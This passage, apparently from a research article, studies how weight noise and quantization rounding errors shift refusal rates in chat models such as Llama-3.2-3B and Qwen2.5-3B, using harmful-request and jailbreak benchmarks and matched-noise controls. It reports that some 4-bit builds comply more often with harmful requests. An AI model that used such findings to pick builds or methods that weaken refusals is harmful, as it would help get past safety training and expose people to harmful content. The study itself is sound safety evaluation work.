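If the threshold argument is right, plain noise should reduce refusals in a model that mostly refuses harmful requests. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, tested this by adding Gaussian noise to all the weights of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They gave the model harmful requests from the HarmBench collection and scored its replies with HarmBench's own classifier, with the safety classifier Llama Guard 3, and by checking whether the reply lacked a standard refusal phrase. The table shows the share of replies each method counted as harmful.

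| Noise level | HarmBench classifier | Llama Guard 3 | No refusal phrase | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.7% | 8.3% | 13.3% | 8.3 |
| 1 | 14.7% | 11.0% | 16.3% | 10.4 |
| 1.5 | 15.7% | 15.3% | 21.7% | 13.9 |
| 2 | 16.7% | 22.3% | 28.3% | 20.8 |

All three measures rose at every step. If the shift grows with the square of the noise, the increases should be in the ratio 1 to 2.25 to 4. The increases were 2.7, 7.0 and 14.0 points for Llama Guard and 3.0, 8.3 and 15.0 for refusal phrases, both slightly steeper than predicted. The HarmBench classifier's increases of 4.0, 5.0 and 6.0 points don't fit the prediction, possibly because a badly damaged model stops refusing but fails to give a usable harmful answer.

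The strongest noise lowered average accuracy on eleven ordinary tasks from 67.8% to 59.9%, so the loss of refusals was part of a general decline. Rounding the weights to 4 bits raised perplexity only to 9.0, yet the three measures rose to 21.0%, 18.3% and 22.8%. Rounding reduced refusals more than the weakest noise did, while doing less damage to performance on ordinary text. Liu and colleagues did not match the size of the noise to that of the rounding error, so this comparison can't show whether the pattern of the rounding errors caused the difference.

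They also gave the model 100 more steps of safety training and repeated the strongest noise. Without noise, the three measures were now 6.7%, 5.7% and 7.3%. The noise added 5.3, 5.0 and 7.3 percentage points, compared with 6.0, 14.0 and 15.0 before the extra training. This is what one would expect if the training moved margins away from the threshold, so that the noise could flip fewer refusals.

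## How rounding errors come to share a direction

An offset shared by many prompts can move a refusal rate much further than noise of the same size. Rounding can create such an offset even when the weight errors average to zero. Each error multiplies an activation, and if that activation is usually positive, the error shifts the layer's output in the same direction on most prompts. Later layers may amplify or shrink this shift, and a model that runs the same layer many times adds it again on every pass.

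The studies that trace this process measured the accuracy of image classifiers and puzzle solvers, the probability that language models assign to text, and the collapse of a training run. None measured refusals, social bias or other value-related behavior. They explain how rounding errors can come to share a direction, but tests on refusals are needed to find out whether the errors in a chat model combine to make it refuse more or less often.

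### The average error of one layer

Suppose a unit in a layer multiplies four inputs by four weights and adds the products. The rounding errors on the weights are +0.01, −0.01, +0.01 and −0.01, which average zero. If the inputs average 3, 1, 2 and 0, the average error in the output is

0.01 × 3 − 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 2 − 0.01 × 0 = 0.04

For a whole layer, let **ε** be the matrix of weight errors and E[**x**] the vector of average inputs. Then

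average output error = **ε** E[**x**]

The weight errors are the same for every input, so averaging over inputs doesn't reduce them. The average output error is zero only if the average inputs are zero or their products with the weight errors happen to cancel. In many image classifiers, the average inputs can't be zero because the previous layer replaces every negative value with zero.

This became a practical problem when engineers tried to run image classifiers on phones. In *Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction*, Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues (2019) studied MobileNetV2, a compact classifier whose accuracy had fallen from 70.9% to 0.1% in an earlier attempt at 8-bit rounding. They compared one layer's outputs before and after rounding its weights and found that the average output of many channels had shifted up or down. Engineers had commonly assumed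 that rounding errors cancel within a layer and leave its average output unchanged.

These shifts caused only part of the damage. The 8-bit version used one grid for each whole matrix of weights (per-tensor scaling), although the channels within a matrix had very different ranges. If one channel's weights run from −128 to 128, an 8-bit grid has steps of about 1, and all the weights in a channel that runs from −0.5 to 0.5 round to zero. Nagel and colleagues therefore rescaled the channels to similar ranges as well as correcting the average errors.

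Rounding shifts activations more in MobileNets than in most networks because many MobileNet layers compute each output from only nine weights in a channel. Finkelstein, Almog and Grobman explain in *Fighting Quantization Bias With Bias* (2019) that the sum of *k* independent rounding errors typically grows as √*k*, while the output grows roughly as *k*, so the relative shift shrinks as 1/√*k*. In one channel with nine weights, they measured a relative mean error in the weights of 0.239 and saw a clear shift in the activations. In a channel with 27 weights, the relative error was 0.029 and they could hardly see a shift.

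By the same estimate, a unit with 4,096 inputs, a common size in language models, would have a relative shift about 21 times smaller than a unit with nine. The real reduction is probably smaller, because the estimate assumes that all the inputs have similar averages. In language models, a few activations are far larger than the rest, so fewer terms cancel each other. Finkelstein and colleagues also found shifts in Inception v1, a classifier without nine-weight layers, so small layers can't be the only source. They suggest that errors from earlier layers contribute.

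### Bias correction and what it leaves behind

Most layers in these classifiers add a constant, called a bias, to each output. The name is unrelated to biased error. **Bias correction** subtracts the average output error from this constant. In the four-weight example, it would lower the constant by 0.04, returning the unit's average output to its original value.

The correction requires knowing each layer's average inputs. Nagel and colleagues estimated them from statistics the network already stores for normalization, so they needed no images. Finkelstein and colleagues ran 8 to 64 images through the original and rounded networks and compared the activations. They worked through the network one layer at a time, because correcting one layer changes the inputs to the next and therefore its average error.

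Bias correction removes only the average error. If the four inputs are 1, 3, 0 and 2, the rounded unit's output is 0.04 too low, and the correction lowers it by another 0.04. So inputs that differ from the average in a consistent way still produce a consistent error after the correction.

Harmful and harmless requests differ in this way, since the refusal direction is itself a difference between their average activations. It follows from the formula that the same weight errors can cause one average output error on harmful requests and another on harmless ones. The difference is

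**ε** (E[**x**] on harmful requests − E[**x**] on harmless requests)

A correction based on ordinary text subtracts the same constant from both, so this difference doesn't change. Whether the difference favors refusal or compliance depends on the signs of the particular errors and on what later layers do with them, so the formula alone doesn't determine it.

### From one layer to the next

A language model passes the error from each layer through all the layers after it. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, describe the accumulation with a recurrence:

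*R*ₗ₊₁ ≈ *G*ₗ*R*ₗ + *Q*ₗ

Here *R*ₗ is the squared size of the error entering layer *l*, divided by the squared size of the original activations. The gain *G*ₗ is the factor by which the layer enlarges or shrinks this error, and *Q*ₗ is the new error from rounding the layer's own weights.

Zhou and colleagues measured the gain by feeding the rounded model's activations into the original layer and comparing the layer's output with its normal output. They measured the new error separately, by feeding the original activations into the rounded layer.

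Small differences in gain have large effects over many layers. Suppose each of 28 layers adds a new error of 0.001:

| Gain at every layer | Error after 28 layers |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.009 |
| 1 | 0.028 |
| 1.1 | 0.134 |

They applied the recurrence to five Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights, rounded to 3 bits with GPTQ. Inherited error made up the largest share of the total at every depth. In the two smallest models, the middle layers kept amplifying it. In the larger models, the gain mostly stayed near or slightly below one, with a few isolated peaks, and most layers also added less new error.

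The larger models kept more of their ability. Zhou and colleagues measured the share of accuracy above guessing that survived rounding, averaged over tests of common sense, knowledge and reasoning:

| Qwen3 model | 4 bits | 3 bits | 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion weights | 70.8% | 30.6% | 6.3% |
| 1.7 billion | 80.7% | 44.2% | 3.6% |
| 4 billion | 95.4% | 72.4% | 2.5% |
| 8 billion | 95.9% | 81.2% | 2.2% |
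| 14 billion | 98.1% | 87.9% | 8.4% |

Since *R* is a squared size, it has no sign and can't be used to tell whether the errors push the model toward refusal or compliance. But the recurrence gives some indirect evidence about direction. The exact equation has another term that includes the overlap between the inherited error and the new one. This overlap is positive when the two errors point the same way and zero when they are at right angles.

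Zhou and colleagues reproduced the measured accumulation well without the overlap term, which suggests that successive layers add errors mostly at right angles to those they receive, much as if the errors were independent. On a logarithmic scale, the simple recurrence explained 98% of the variation on a common-sense test and 92% on a set of math problems. If the errors from all 28 layers pointed the same way and the gain were one, their sizes would add, rather than the squares of their sizes. The total would then be 0.784, 28 times the figure in the first table.

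This evidence is loose because modest discrepancies are hard to see on a logarithmic scale, and the omitted term did matter at some layers, particularly in the 8-billion-weight model on math problems. The evidence also doesn't rule out a small shared component in the rounding errors, which can matter as much as all the random parts together when a model has a billion weights.

Zhou and colleagues also split the new error at each layer into the size of the weight error and how much a prompt's activations magnify it. A build's weight errors are the same for every prompt, but math problems magnified them more than encyclopedia text or common-sense questions did. One build can therefore make larger errors on one kind of prompt than on another. The rounding method also affects both parts of the error, and round-to-nearest produced large weight errors that the activations magnified strongly. On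 a slightly larger set of tests, Qwen3-8B at 3 bits kept 37.9% of its ability with round-to-nearest and 83.3% with GPTQ.

### Different methods damage the same texts

If errors depend so much on the prompt, different methods might do the most damage to the same prompts. Chang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Do Some Inputs Break Low-Bit LLM Quantization?*, using 10,000 web documents and four models with 7 to 70 billion weights. They rounded each model to 3 or 4 bits with several methods, including AWQ, GPTQ and a format with unevenly spaced grid points. They then measured each document's likelihood loss, which is the rise in its average negative log-probability per token.

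Over 50 pairs of methods, the average correlation between these rises was 0.82. It was lower for Qwen2.5-7B, at 0.66. Documents in the worst-affected tenth under both methods in a pair made up 51% of those in the worst-affected tenth under at least one, compared with about 5% by chance.

The original model's activations largely predicted the documents on which 3-bit rounding would do more damage. In the final layer, activation size had an average correlation of between −0.66 and −0.80 with this damage, depending on the model. Smaller activations went with more damage, which is surprising because large activations should magnify weight errors.

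Chang and colleagues traced this to normalization, which rescales the activations before a layer multiplies them by its weights. In most documents, a few very large entries account for much of the activations' size. Normalization divides all the entries by the overall size, and its learned weights then shrink many of the large ones further. Documents without these large entries have smaller activations before normalization but larger ones after it, so the rounding errors in the layer's weights have a larger effect on its output.

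Repairs to the rounded models showed that inherited error did most of the harm, as in Zhou and colleagues' measurements. On the worst-affected documents, 3-bit AWQ raised the perplexity of a 12-billion-weight Mistral model from 5.60 to 8.67. Restoring the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered it only to 8.05. Another 3-bit method raised Llama3-8B's perplexity from 5.62 to 11.02. Chang and colleagues then restored the weights of the gates, the parts of each layer that control how much of a signal passes through, which lowered perplexity only to 10.45. Giving the gates the original model's activations lowered it to 6.53.

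The correlation of 0.82 shows that the methods do the most damage to the same texts, but not that they push the model the same way. Likelihood loss depends heavily on the squares of the errors, which discard their sign, so two builds could both lose a lot of likelihood on a prompt while one moved toward refusal and the other toward compliance. Random noise might well damage the same documents, because normalization would magnify any weight error in the same way.

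Testing whether two methods share a direction would require measuring the signed change in the refusal margin under each method on the same prompts. If most prompts moved toward compliance under both, the methods would share a direction. A high correlation between the changes wouldn't be enough to show this, since it could also arise if both methods pushed the same prompts toward refusal and the same others toward compliance.

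### A bias repeated in a loop

An ordinary language model passes each token through different layers, whose average errors may point in different directions. A recursive model repeatedly applies the same layers to their own output, so any average error in those layers recurs on each pass.

Let **e**ₜ be the model's error after *t* passes, and let each pass multiply the existing error by a matrix *J* and add an average new error **μ**. If *J* shrinks errors in every direction, the average error settles at the point where the shrinkage on each pass equals the addition:

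average **e** → (*I* − *J*)⁻¹ **μ**

*I* is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. In one dimension, suppose each pass keeps 0.9 of the error and adds a bias of 0.01. The error then settles at 0.01/(1 − 0.9) = 0.1, ten times the bias. If each pass instead adds independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.01, the error settles into varying around zero with a standard deviation of 0.01/√(1 − 0.9²) ≈ 0.023.

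| Share of error kept on each pass | Bias of 0.01 settles at | Noise of 0.01 settles at a spread of |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.012 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.023 |
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.071 |

The error from the bias takes time to accumulate. If 0.9 of the error is kept from each pass to the next, the bias has produced an error of only 0.027 after three passes, while the noise has a spread of 0.016.

The matrix version also explains how errors can come to share a direction they didn't share at first. Suppose each pass keeps 0.9 of the existing error in one direction and 0.5 in another, then adds a bias of 0.01 in both. The errors settle at 0.1 and 0.02, so the total error points mostly in the direction where errors fade more slowly.

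*Quantizing Recursive Reasoning Models* (Ingolfsson, Tahir and colleagues, 2026) tested this on the Tiny Recursive Model, a network of about seven million weights that solves puzzles by repeatedly refining an answer. Its inner layers run 336 times per Sudoku puzzle. A puzzle counts as solved only if all 81 cells are right. The table shows the results of rounding both the weights and the activations.

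| Precision | Scaling | Sudoku solved | Mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | 84.1% | 84.7% |
| 8 bits | Per tensor | 84.0% | 83.6% |
| 4 bits | Per tensor | 0.0% | 73.5% |
| 4 bits | Per block of 32 | 80.1% | 84.7% |

With per-tensor 4-bit rounding, the model filled in only about a quarter of the Sudoku cells correctly. Its internal state also stayed far from the original model's, whereas with 8-bit rounding it moved closer over successive passes. Performance on mazes dropped less, probably because the model settles on a maze solution in about three steps and the error has less time to build up.

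Per-block scaling used the same number of bits for each value but gave each block of 32 values its own scale, which can remove a bias in the rounding errors. For example, if the largest value in a tensor is 7, a 4-bit grid from −7 to 7 has steps of 1, so activations of 0.30 and 0.35 both become zero, with errors of −0.30 and −0.35. If most small activations are positive, rounding them to zero makes most of the errors negative. A block whose largest value is 0.8 can use steps of 0.125, so the same two activations become 0.25 and 0.375. Their errors are then −0.05 and +0.025, which are much smaller and partly cancel.

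Several experiments support the idea that repeated bias caused the failure. The rounded model's state departed from the original's mainly in one direction, which hardly changed between steps, with a cosine similarity of 0.99 on Sudoku. This direction was also similar across puzzles, scoring about 0.9 on a measure where 1 means the same direction. The agreement across puzzles is the better evidence, because a loop that has settled into one state repeats the same rounding error on every pass, so its steps can agree even without a bias common to all puzzles.

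Ingolfsson and colleagues also varied the number of passes. More passes raised the original model's share of correct Sudoku cells from 81% to 94%, but lowered the 4-bit model's from 35% to 25%. They then trained a model with separate weights for different positions in the loop, so that it reused each weight 48 times instead of 336. The 4-bit version of this model got 54% of the cells right, about twice as many as before, but solved only 1.6% of the puzzles.

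In another experiment, they added random noise to the 4-bit model and ran each puzzle up to 16 times, hoping that one run would escape the bias. Accuracy stayed at 0.0%, while the same procedure raised the original model's accuracy to 93.3%. These results are consistent with a shared bias, but adding noise to a model that has already failed can't show what noise alone would do. A more direct test would replace the rounding errors with unbiased errors of the same size.

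The size of the errors probably matters as well as their bias. In the layers that the model reused most, per-tensor 4-bit rounding caused activation errors 1.1 to 1.65 times as large as the activations. Errors that large are harmful even before they accumulate. Recalculating the single scale on every pass, which makes the error vary from pass to pass, didn't help with Sudoku and reduced the maze score to zero.

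The source of the errors is also less clear than the main result suggests. Rounding only the weights to 4 bits left Sudoku accuracy at 78.5%, so most of the lost accuracy came from rounding the activations. But when the weights kept a single scale per tensor, even very fine scaling of the activations raised accuracy only to 15.0%. The score of 80.1% required separate scales for blocks of both weights and activations.

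The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to the 4-bit chat models that people run on laptops. Those models already divide their weights into blocks, don't round activations to 4 bits, and apply each layer once per token. The difference between how bias and noise behave under repetition still applies.

### A training run that rounding destroyed

Training is also a loop, because each step changes the weights that the next step starts from. In *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, Qiu and Yao (2025) used this loop to explain a failure that programmers had reported for more than two years. Training GPT-2, a small language model, in a 16-bit format called BF16 could make the loss suddenly explode after several thousand steps.

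The failure occurred with flash attention, a memory-saving way to calculate attention. In attention, a model scores earlier tokens for relevance and uses the scores to take a weighted average of their value vectors. The program subtracts the highest score from all the scores, exponentiates the results to get attention weights, multiplies the value vectors by these weights and adds up the products. It then divides the total by the sum of the weights.

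Qiu and Yao traced the explosion through five steps:

1. The highest score becomes exp(0), which is exactly 1. When several tokens tie for the highest score, they all get an attention weight of 1, and their values enter the sum unchanged.
2. In some positions of the value vectors, most values are negative. Adding two of them often gives a result that needs one more binary digit than BF16 can store, and rounding tends to make it more negative.
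3. In the same positions, the gradient of the loss with respect to the attention output is also mostly negative. Flash attention multiplies the output by this gradient, and the product of two negative errors and gradients makes an intermediate number too large.
4. The excess in that number multiplies a matrix that contributes to the weight update. These matrices look alike across tokens and training steps, so positive excesses keep adding nearly the same matrix to the error.
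5. The affected weights and activations grow abnormally until the loss explodes.

The second step is surprising, because BF16 rounds to the nearest available number and should favor neither direction. In one addition from their analysis, the exact sum was −4.70399, and the nearest BF16 numbers were −4.6875 and −4.71875. The sum was just below their midpoint, −4.703125, so the program correctly rounded it to −4.71875, with an error of −0.01476.

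Sums of two BF16 numbers of similar size tend to fall either on a number that BF16 can store or exactly halfway between two of them. The smaller terms in the attention sum then add a little more. If the sum was at a midpoint, this addition pushes it past the midpoint, so it rounds away from zero with an error of nearly half the gap between neighboring storable numbers. If the sum was at a storable number, rounding drops the addition. In the example, the addition was about 0.0009, so the two possible errors would be −0.0148 and +0.0009. If they were equally common, the average error would be about −0.007, even though every rounding was correct.

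Qiu and Yao narrowed down the source of the failure by changing one part of the calculation at a time. Using flash attention in only the second of the model's twelve layers reproduced the failure, and replacing flash attention in that layer alone prevented it. Calculating just the product of attention weights and values in 32 bits also prevented it. Over 100 training steps before the explosion, the running total of the errors in the intermediate number stayed positive.

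The fix keeps the calculation in BF16 but changes the rounding. When several scores tie for the highest, the program subtracts a different number from them, chosen so that every attention weight is below 1. The final division cancels this change, so in exact arithmetic the result would be the same. With the fix, a small GPT-2 trained without an explosion for 600,000 steps under each of two optimizers, and a medium one did so for 100,000 steps. Since the fix affects only rounding, this is strong evidence that the bias caused the failure.

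Qiu and Yao studied one failure in one family of models, and they leave open whether the same thing happens in larger models or in 8-bit formats. A finished 4-bit build also lacks the feedback that made this bias so destructive, because errors on one prompt can't change the weights it uses for the next.

### Rounding up or down at random

Stochastic rounding would make the average error of each of these additions zero. The exact sum of −4.70399 lies 53% of the way from −4.6875 to −4.71875, so the program would round it to −4.71875 with 53% probability and to −4.6875 with 47% probability.

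With ordinary rounding, 1,000 errors like those in the example would add up to about −7. With stochastic rounding, if each rounding choice is independent, the total would typically be about 0.4 in either direction. Ingolfsson and colleagues mention stochastic rounding as one of the techniques that can make 4-bit training of language models nearly lossless.

Stochastic rounding adds more noise than rounding to nearest. It can move a number by almost a full step instead of at most half a step, which doubles the per-weight error bound. For numbers spread evenly between grid points, it also doubles the average squared error, from 1/12 to 1/6 of a squared step. By the threshold formula, this would also double the shift from undirected noise. The computer also has to generate random bits for every rounding.

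Stochastic rounding works best when rounding is repeated with new random choices, as it is for activations or during training. Quantization rounds a build's stored weights only once, so even random rounding leaves the build with one fixed set of errors. A layer's average output error is still **ε** E[**x**], the weight errors times the average input, which can shift the outputs for many prompts in the same direction.

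## Real rounding error tested against random error of the same size

Arithmetic alone doesn't determine whether a build's weight errors make it refuse more or less often. To test whether the pattern of those errors matters, an experimenter can make other copies of the model with weight errors of the same size in a different pattern, then check whether refusals change in the same way.

Gong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes Quantization for Large Language Models Hard?*, made this comparison for general performance. They rounded the weights and activations of two BLOOM and two LLaMA models to 8 bits, and separately added artificial noise of the same size as the rounding error to each matrix. They scored the models on LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. The noise did about as much harm as rounding in the BLOOM models, but much more in the LLaMA models. Noise that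 grew with the size of the value it disturbed did the least harm, while noise concentrated on small values almost destroyed performance. The shape of the noise distribution made little difference.

The size of an error therefore didn't determine how much damage it did, even on an ordinary test of ability. A drop in accuracy also doesn't show whether a model would refuse more or less. Kaya tested this on three small chat models in November 2026, with controls made from the real rounding error.

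### Three models, two settings and an 8-bit baseline

The models were Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-4B. The main build used the default format of mlx-lm, a program for running models on Apple computers. This format rounds to nearest at 4 bits in blocks of 64. The original and the build received the same prompts and always generated the top-scoring token at each step. A larger model, Qwen2.5-14B, judged whether each reply fulfilled the request.

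In the "forced start" setting, the model received 562 harmful requests and continued a compliant reply whose first eight tokens were already written. Weakened refusal should be easiest to see in this setting, because safety training acts mainly on the first few tokens. In the "free start" setting, the model wrote its reply from the beginning for each of 400 jailbreak prompts, which are harmful requests worded to get around refusal. This setting is closer to how people misuse models.

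The 8-bit builds served as the null, showing how much changes when nothing important should. In the forced start, the judged outcome changed on 9.6% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 3.0% for Qwen3-4B and, as reported earlier, 10.1% for Llama. The rates of harmful replies moved by only +0.7, −1.2 and −1.2 points, all within chance. At 4 bits, the outcome changed on 18.0% of prompts for Qwen2.5-3B, 18.5% for Llama and 8.0% for Qwen3-4B, which is not much more than ordinary sampling causes. When the program chose tokens at random according to their probabilities, two runs of the original Llama disagreed on 18.9% of prompts, and the original and the 4-bit build disagreed on 19.4%.

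### Two shifts with opposite signs

The table shows how the default 4-bit build changed the rate of harmful or compliant replies, in percentage points.

| Setting | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forced start | 0.0 | +6.2 | −1.6 |
| Free start | −10.3 | −2.3 | +3.8 |

Only two of these shifts are significant. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's rate of harmful replies rose from 18.0% to 24.2% (95% interval for the shift, +2.8 to +9.8 points). The outcome changed toward harm on 68 prompts and away from it on 33. With a free start, Llama's compliance fell from 45.0% to 34.8% (interval −14.0 to −6.2 points), with 54 prompts changing away from compliance and 13 toward it. On the same prompts, compliance in Llama's 8-bit build fell by 1.3 points, which is not significant.

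Kaya first noticed the free-start effects on 200 other prompts, where Llama shifted by −14.5 points and Qwen3-4B by +10.0. Both effects shrank on the 400 new prompts. After correction for the number of tests, Qwen3-4B's was no longer significant, but Llama's still was, which makes it more convincing.

The 4-bit Llama refused plain, safe requests about as often as before, but it refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. This suggests that it responds more strongly to the style of a request and is no better at recognizing harm, so it would be wrong to call it safer. The comparison was exploratory and needs repeating.

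The two settings use different prompts as well as different starts. To separate their effects, Kaya supplied a generic compliant opening on the jailbreak prompts. Llama's shift nearly disappeared, at −1.3 points, so it seems to depend on Llama generating its own first tokens. Qwen2.5-3B didn't shift on those prompts with either start, and its effect may depend on a particular kind of request or a more strongly compliant opening.

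### The same amount of error in other patterns

Let *W* be the original weights and *E* the real rounding errors. The controls are unquantized models whose weights differ from *W* by a chosen error. One control uses *W* + *E* to check that the method works. It shifted Qwen2.5-3B by +4.8 points and Llama by −10.7, close to the shifts in the real builds.

The reversed control uses *W* − *E*. Three shuffled controls rearrange the real errors within each row and block of 64. Three Gaussian controls replace the errors in each row with random noise of the same total size. Two more builds apply half and double the real error. These are the shifts in the two cases where the real build had an effect:

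| Change to the weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit build | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Reversed error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled error, three draws | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Gaussian noise, three draws | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Double the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |

The six random controls averaged +0.4 points for Qwen2.5-3B (−2.1 to +2.8) and −1.1 points for Llama (−4.0 to +1.8). The real builds differed from these averages by +5.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B (+3.0 to +8.7) and −9.1 points for Llama (−12.3 to −5.9). Under a rule set in advance, Kaya classed both shifts as specific to the rounding error, because the ranges for the random averages included zero and those for the differences did not.

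The shifts also grew steadily with the dose. A straight line fitted to the results at the reversed, half, full and double doses has a slope of +4.6 points per full dose for Qwen2.5-3B (+3.3 to +5.9) and −7.2 for Llama (−8.8 to −5.6).

### The part that reverses and the part that stays

Comparing the real build with its reversed control splits each shift in two:

reversing part = (real shift − reversed shift) / 2

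remaining part = (real shift + reversed shift) / 2

For Qwen2.5-3B, the reversing part is +4.6 points (+2.8 to +6.4) and the remaining part is +1.6 points. For Llama, the reversing part is −7.0 points (−9.1 to −4.9) and the remaining part is −3.3 points (−6.6 to 0.0).

The reversing part of the shift contains the first-order effects, which change sign when the error does. The remaining part contains the second-order effects and the drift from undirected noise, which keep their sign. By this estimate, about three quarters of Qwen2.5-3B's shift and two thirds of Llama's came from a push that many prompts shared.

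The remaining part has the expected sign in Qwen2.5-3B. The original model complied on only 18% of prompts, so there were more refusals than compliant replies for noise to flip. Llama complied on about half of prompts, so noise should change its compliance rate very little, yet its remaining part is 3.3 points toward refusal. Chance could explain this, since the interval reaches zero, and so could the curvature of the margins.

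The other doses provide a rough check on this split. If the reversing part grows in proportion to the error and the remaining part with its square, half the error should shift Qwen2.5-3B by +2.7 points and Llama by −4.3. The measured shifts were +2.7 and −5.8. Double the error should give +15.6 and −27.2, but the measured shifts were only +10.7 and −17.8. The reversing part alone would give +9.2 and −14.0, which is closer. Either the remaining part is smaller than it looks, or the effect levels off because fewer close decisions are left to change. The doubled builds had also lost a lot of general ability to predict text, so they are the least informative about ordinary 4-bit builds.

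### A shift with almost no likelihood loss

Half the real rounding error lowered Llama's compliance by 5.8 points (interval −9.2 to −2.2), but it lowered the average log-probability on reference text by only 0.005 per token, or about half a percent in probability. The full error lowered log-probability by 0.038 per token. Halving the error therefore kept more than half of the behavioral shift but only about an eighth of the likelihood loss. The model with half the error would probably pass a perplexity check.

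If the loss were purely second-order, halving the error would leave a quarter of it rather than an eighth. The reversed control helps explain the gap. Llama lost 0.061 per token under that control, more than under the real error, so part of the change in likelihood reverses sign with the error. In the real build, this part slightly raised the likelihood of the reference text. When the loss is split in the same way as the shift, the predicted loss at half the error is 0.007, close to the measured 0.005.

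All six of Llama's random controls lost 0.061 to 0.069 in likelihood per token, more than its real 4-bit build did, but their average shift in compliance was close to zero. A general loss of ability is therefore a poor explanation for the real build's 10-point drop in compliance.

No common format produces half a rounding error, so no one would download this build. But it shows that a change too small for the usual check to detect can still alter refusals.

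### How far the controls support the conclusion

Neither reversed build differs significantly from the original. The intervals run from −6.0 to 0.0 for Qwen2.5-3B and from −0.2 to +7.8 for Llama. The evidence for reversal is that each reversed build differs clearly from its real counterpart.

The small number of random draws is a more serious limit. The intervals around the random averages account for the choice of prompts but not for the choice of these six draws. Llama's six random shifts have a standard deviation of 5.0 points, so the shift of −10.3 from real rounding error lies about 1.8 standard deviations from their average. If random shifts follow a bell curve, a seventh draw would land at least that far away about 15% of the time, allowing for the uncertainty in estimating the spread from six draws. For Qwen2.5-3B, the chance is about 5%. Real rounding error had an unusually large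 effect in both models, but random error could plausibly match it.

Reversing and scaling the error can't settle this, because a random error with a large effect should pass the same tests. For example, one Gaussian draw raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points. By the first-order argument, reversing that draw should lower compliance, and doubling it should roughly double the rise.

The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that Llama's shift toward caution and Qwen2.5-3B's shift toward compliance depend on the particular errors in each build, not just on the size of those errors. Both shifts are directional in the strict sense because they exceed the average shift from random error and keep the same sign across doses. It is still unclear whether rounding produces large shifts more often than random error does. That question matters less to someone using one of these builds,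 because every copy of the file has the same fixed errors.

Other comparisons with matched noise also found large differences between draws. In *Bits or permutations?*, 4-bit rounding gave the smallest model a strong preference for one answer position, with a score of 0.53 on a scale where zero means no preference. Two draws of noise with equal power gave scores of 0.15 and 0.37. In a model with 1.7 billion weights, accuracy was higher after rounding (61.8%) than after adding noise (50.0%). Khan and T (2026), in *One Model, Two Precisions*, tested whether disagreement between an 8-bit and a 4-bit copy reveals wrong answers. On a measure where guessing scores 0.5, the rounded copy scored 0.55, and three noisy copies ranged from 0.53 to 0.65. They found no evidence that the signal was specific to rounding.

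The two kinds of random control also shifted Llama's compliance in opposite directions. The shuffled errors lowered it by 4.8 points on average, nearly half the shift from real rounding error, while the Gaussian errors raised it by 2.5. Their pooled average is near zero, which describes neither kind well.

Shuffling errors within a block keeps the block's average error, whereas fresh Gaussian noise does not, and this may matter. If the activations entering a block are mostly positive, the average error pushes the layer's output in the same direction however the individual errors are arranged. Part of Llama's shift could come from these block averages. Kaya didn't test this, and with only three draws of each kind, the difference between shuffled and Gaussian errors could be chance. Qwen2.5-3B didn't show the same pattern, with average shifts of +0.6 for shuffled errors and +0.2 for Gaussian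 errors. Adding the real block averages to Gaussian noise would directly test whether they contribute to the shift.

The size of Qwen2.5-3B's shift depends heavily on who labels the replies. Kaya labeled 400 pairs of replies without knowing which build had written which. Those labels give a shift of +19.4 points, three times the judge's figure, with a wide interval of +6.0 to +33.4. Among the pairs whose two replies the judge had labeled differently, Kaya labeled only the 4-bit reply harmful in 34 and only the original's in 9. Much of the disagreement between Kaya and the judge involved replies cut off at the 128-token limit. Kaya counted a reply as harmful once it had clearly begun to help, while the judge tended to do so only once the harmful content itself appeared.

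Llama Guard 3, a separate safety classifier, agreed on the direction of both main shifts, with +11.0 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.2 for Llama. But there are no human labels for Llama's free-start replies or for any of the controls, so those comparisons depend on the judge, which is itself a 4-bit model from the Qwen family.

### Other ways of rounding to about 4 bits

If the pattern of errors matters, different quantization methods should produce different shifts. They did, even when they used similar numbers of bits. MXFP4, listed in the table, is a format with unevenly spaced values.

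| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, free start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default 4-bit | 4.5 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.5 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.5 | failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| llama.cpp Q4_K_M | 5.0 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

The GPTQ build of Qwen2.5-3B could barely predict text, so Kaya excluded it. Q4_K_M is the most encouraging case, since neither of its shifts is significant. It still changed 15.8% of Qwen2.5-3B's outcomes and 11.5% of Llama's. Its extra bits don't explain the result for Qwen2.5-3B, because an mlx-lm build with blocks of 32 also takes 5 bits per weight and shifted that model by +4.1 points. A mixed build that keeps some matrices at 6 bits shifted it by +8.0 points.

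Of the working mlx-lm builds, MXFP4 lost the most likelihood in both models, yet it left Qwen2.5-3B's rate almost unchanged and had the largest effect on Llama's. Its errors barely overlap with the default build's, with a typical cosine similarity of 0.07 in Llama. By the first-order formula, that overlap would account for less than one point of the 16-point change in Llama's rate. GPTQ's errors had a similarity of 0.32 to the default build's, which would account for roughly half of its 5.2-point change.

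Llama therefore became less compliant under several different kinds of error, including the shuffled ones. The cause could be some shared feature of rounding, such as the block averages, or damage to the weights in general may make Llama slightly more likely to refuse. The results with AWQ, Q4_K_M and Gaussian noise are evidence against a strong general effect.

### The refusal direction moved without a matching change in behavior

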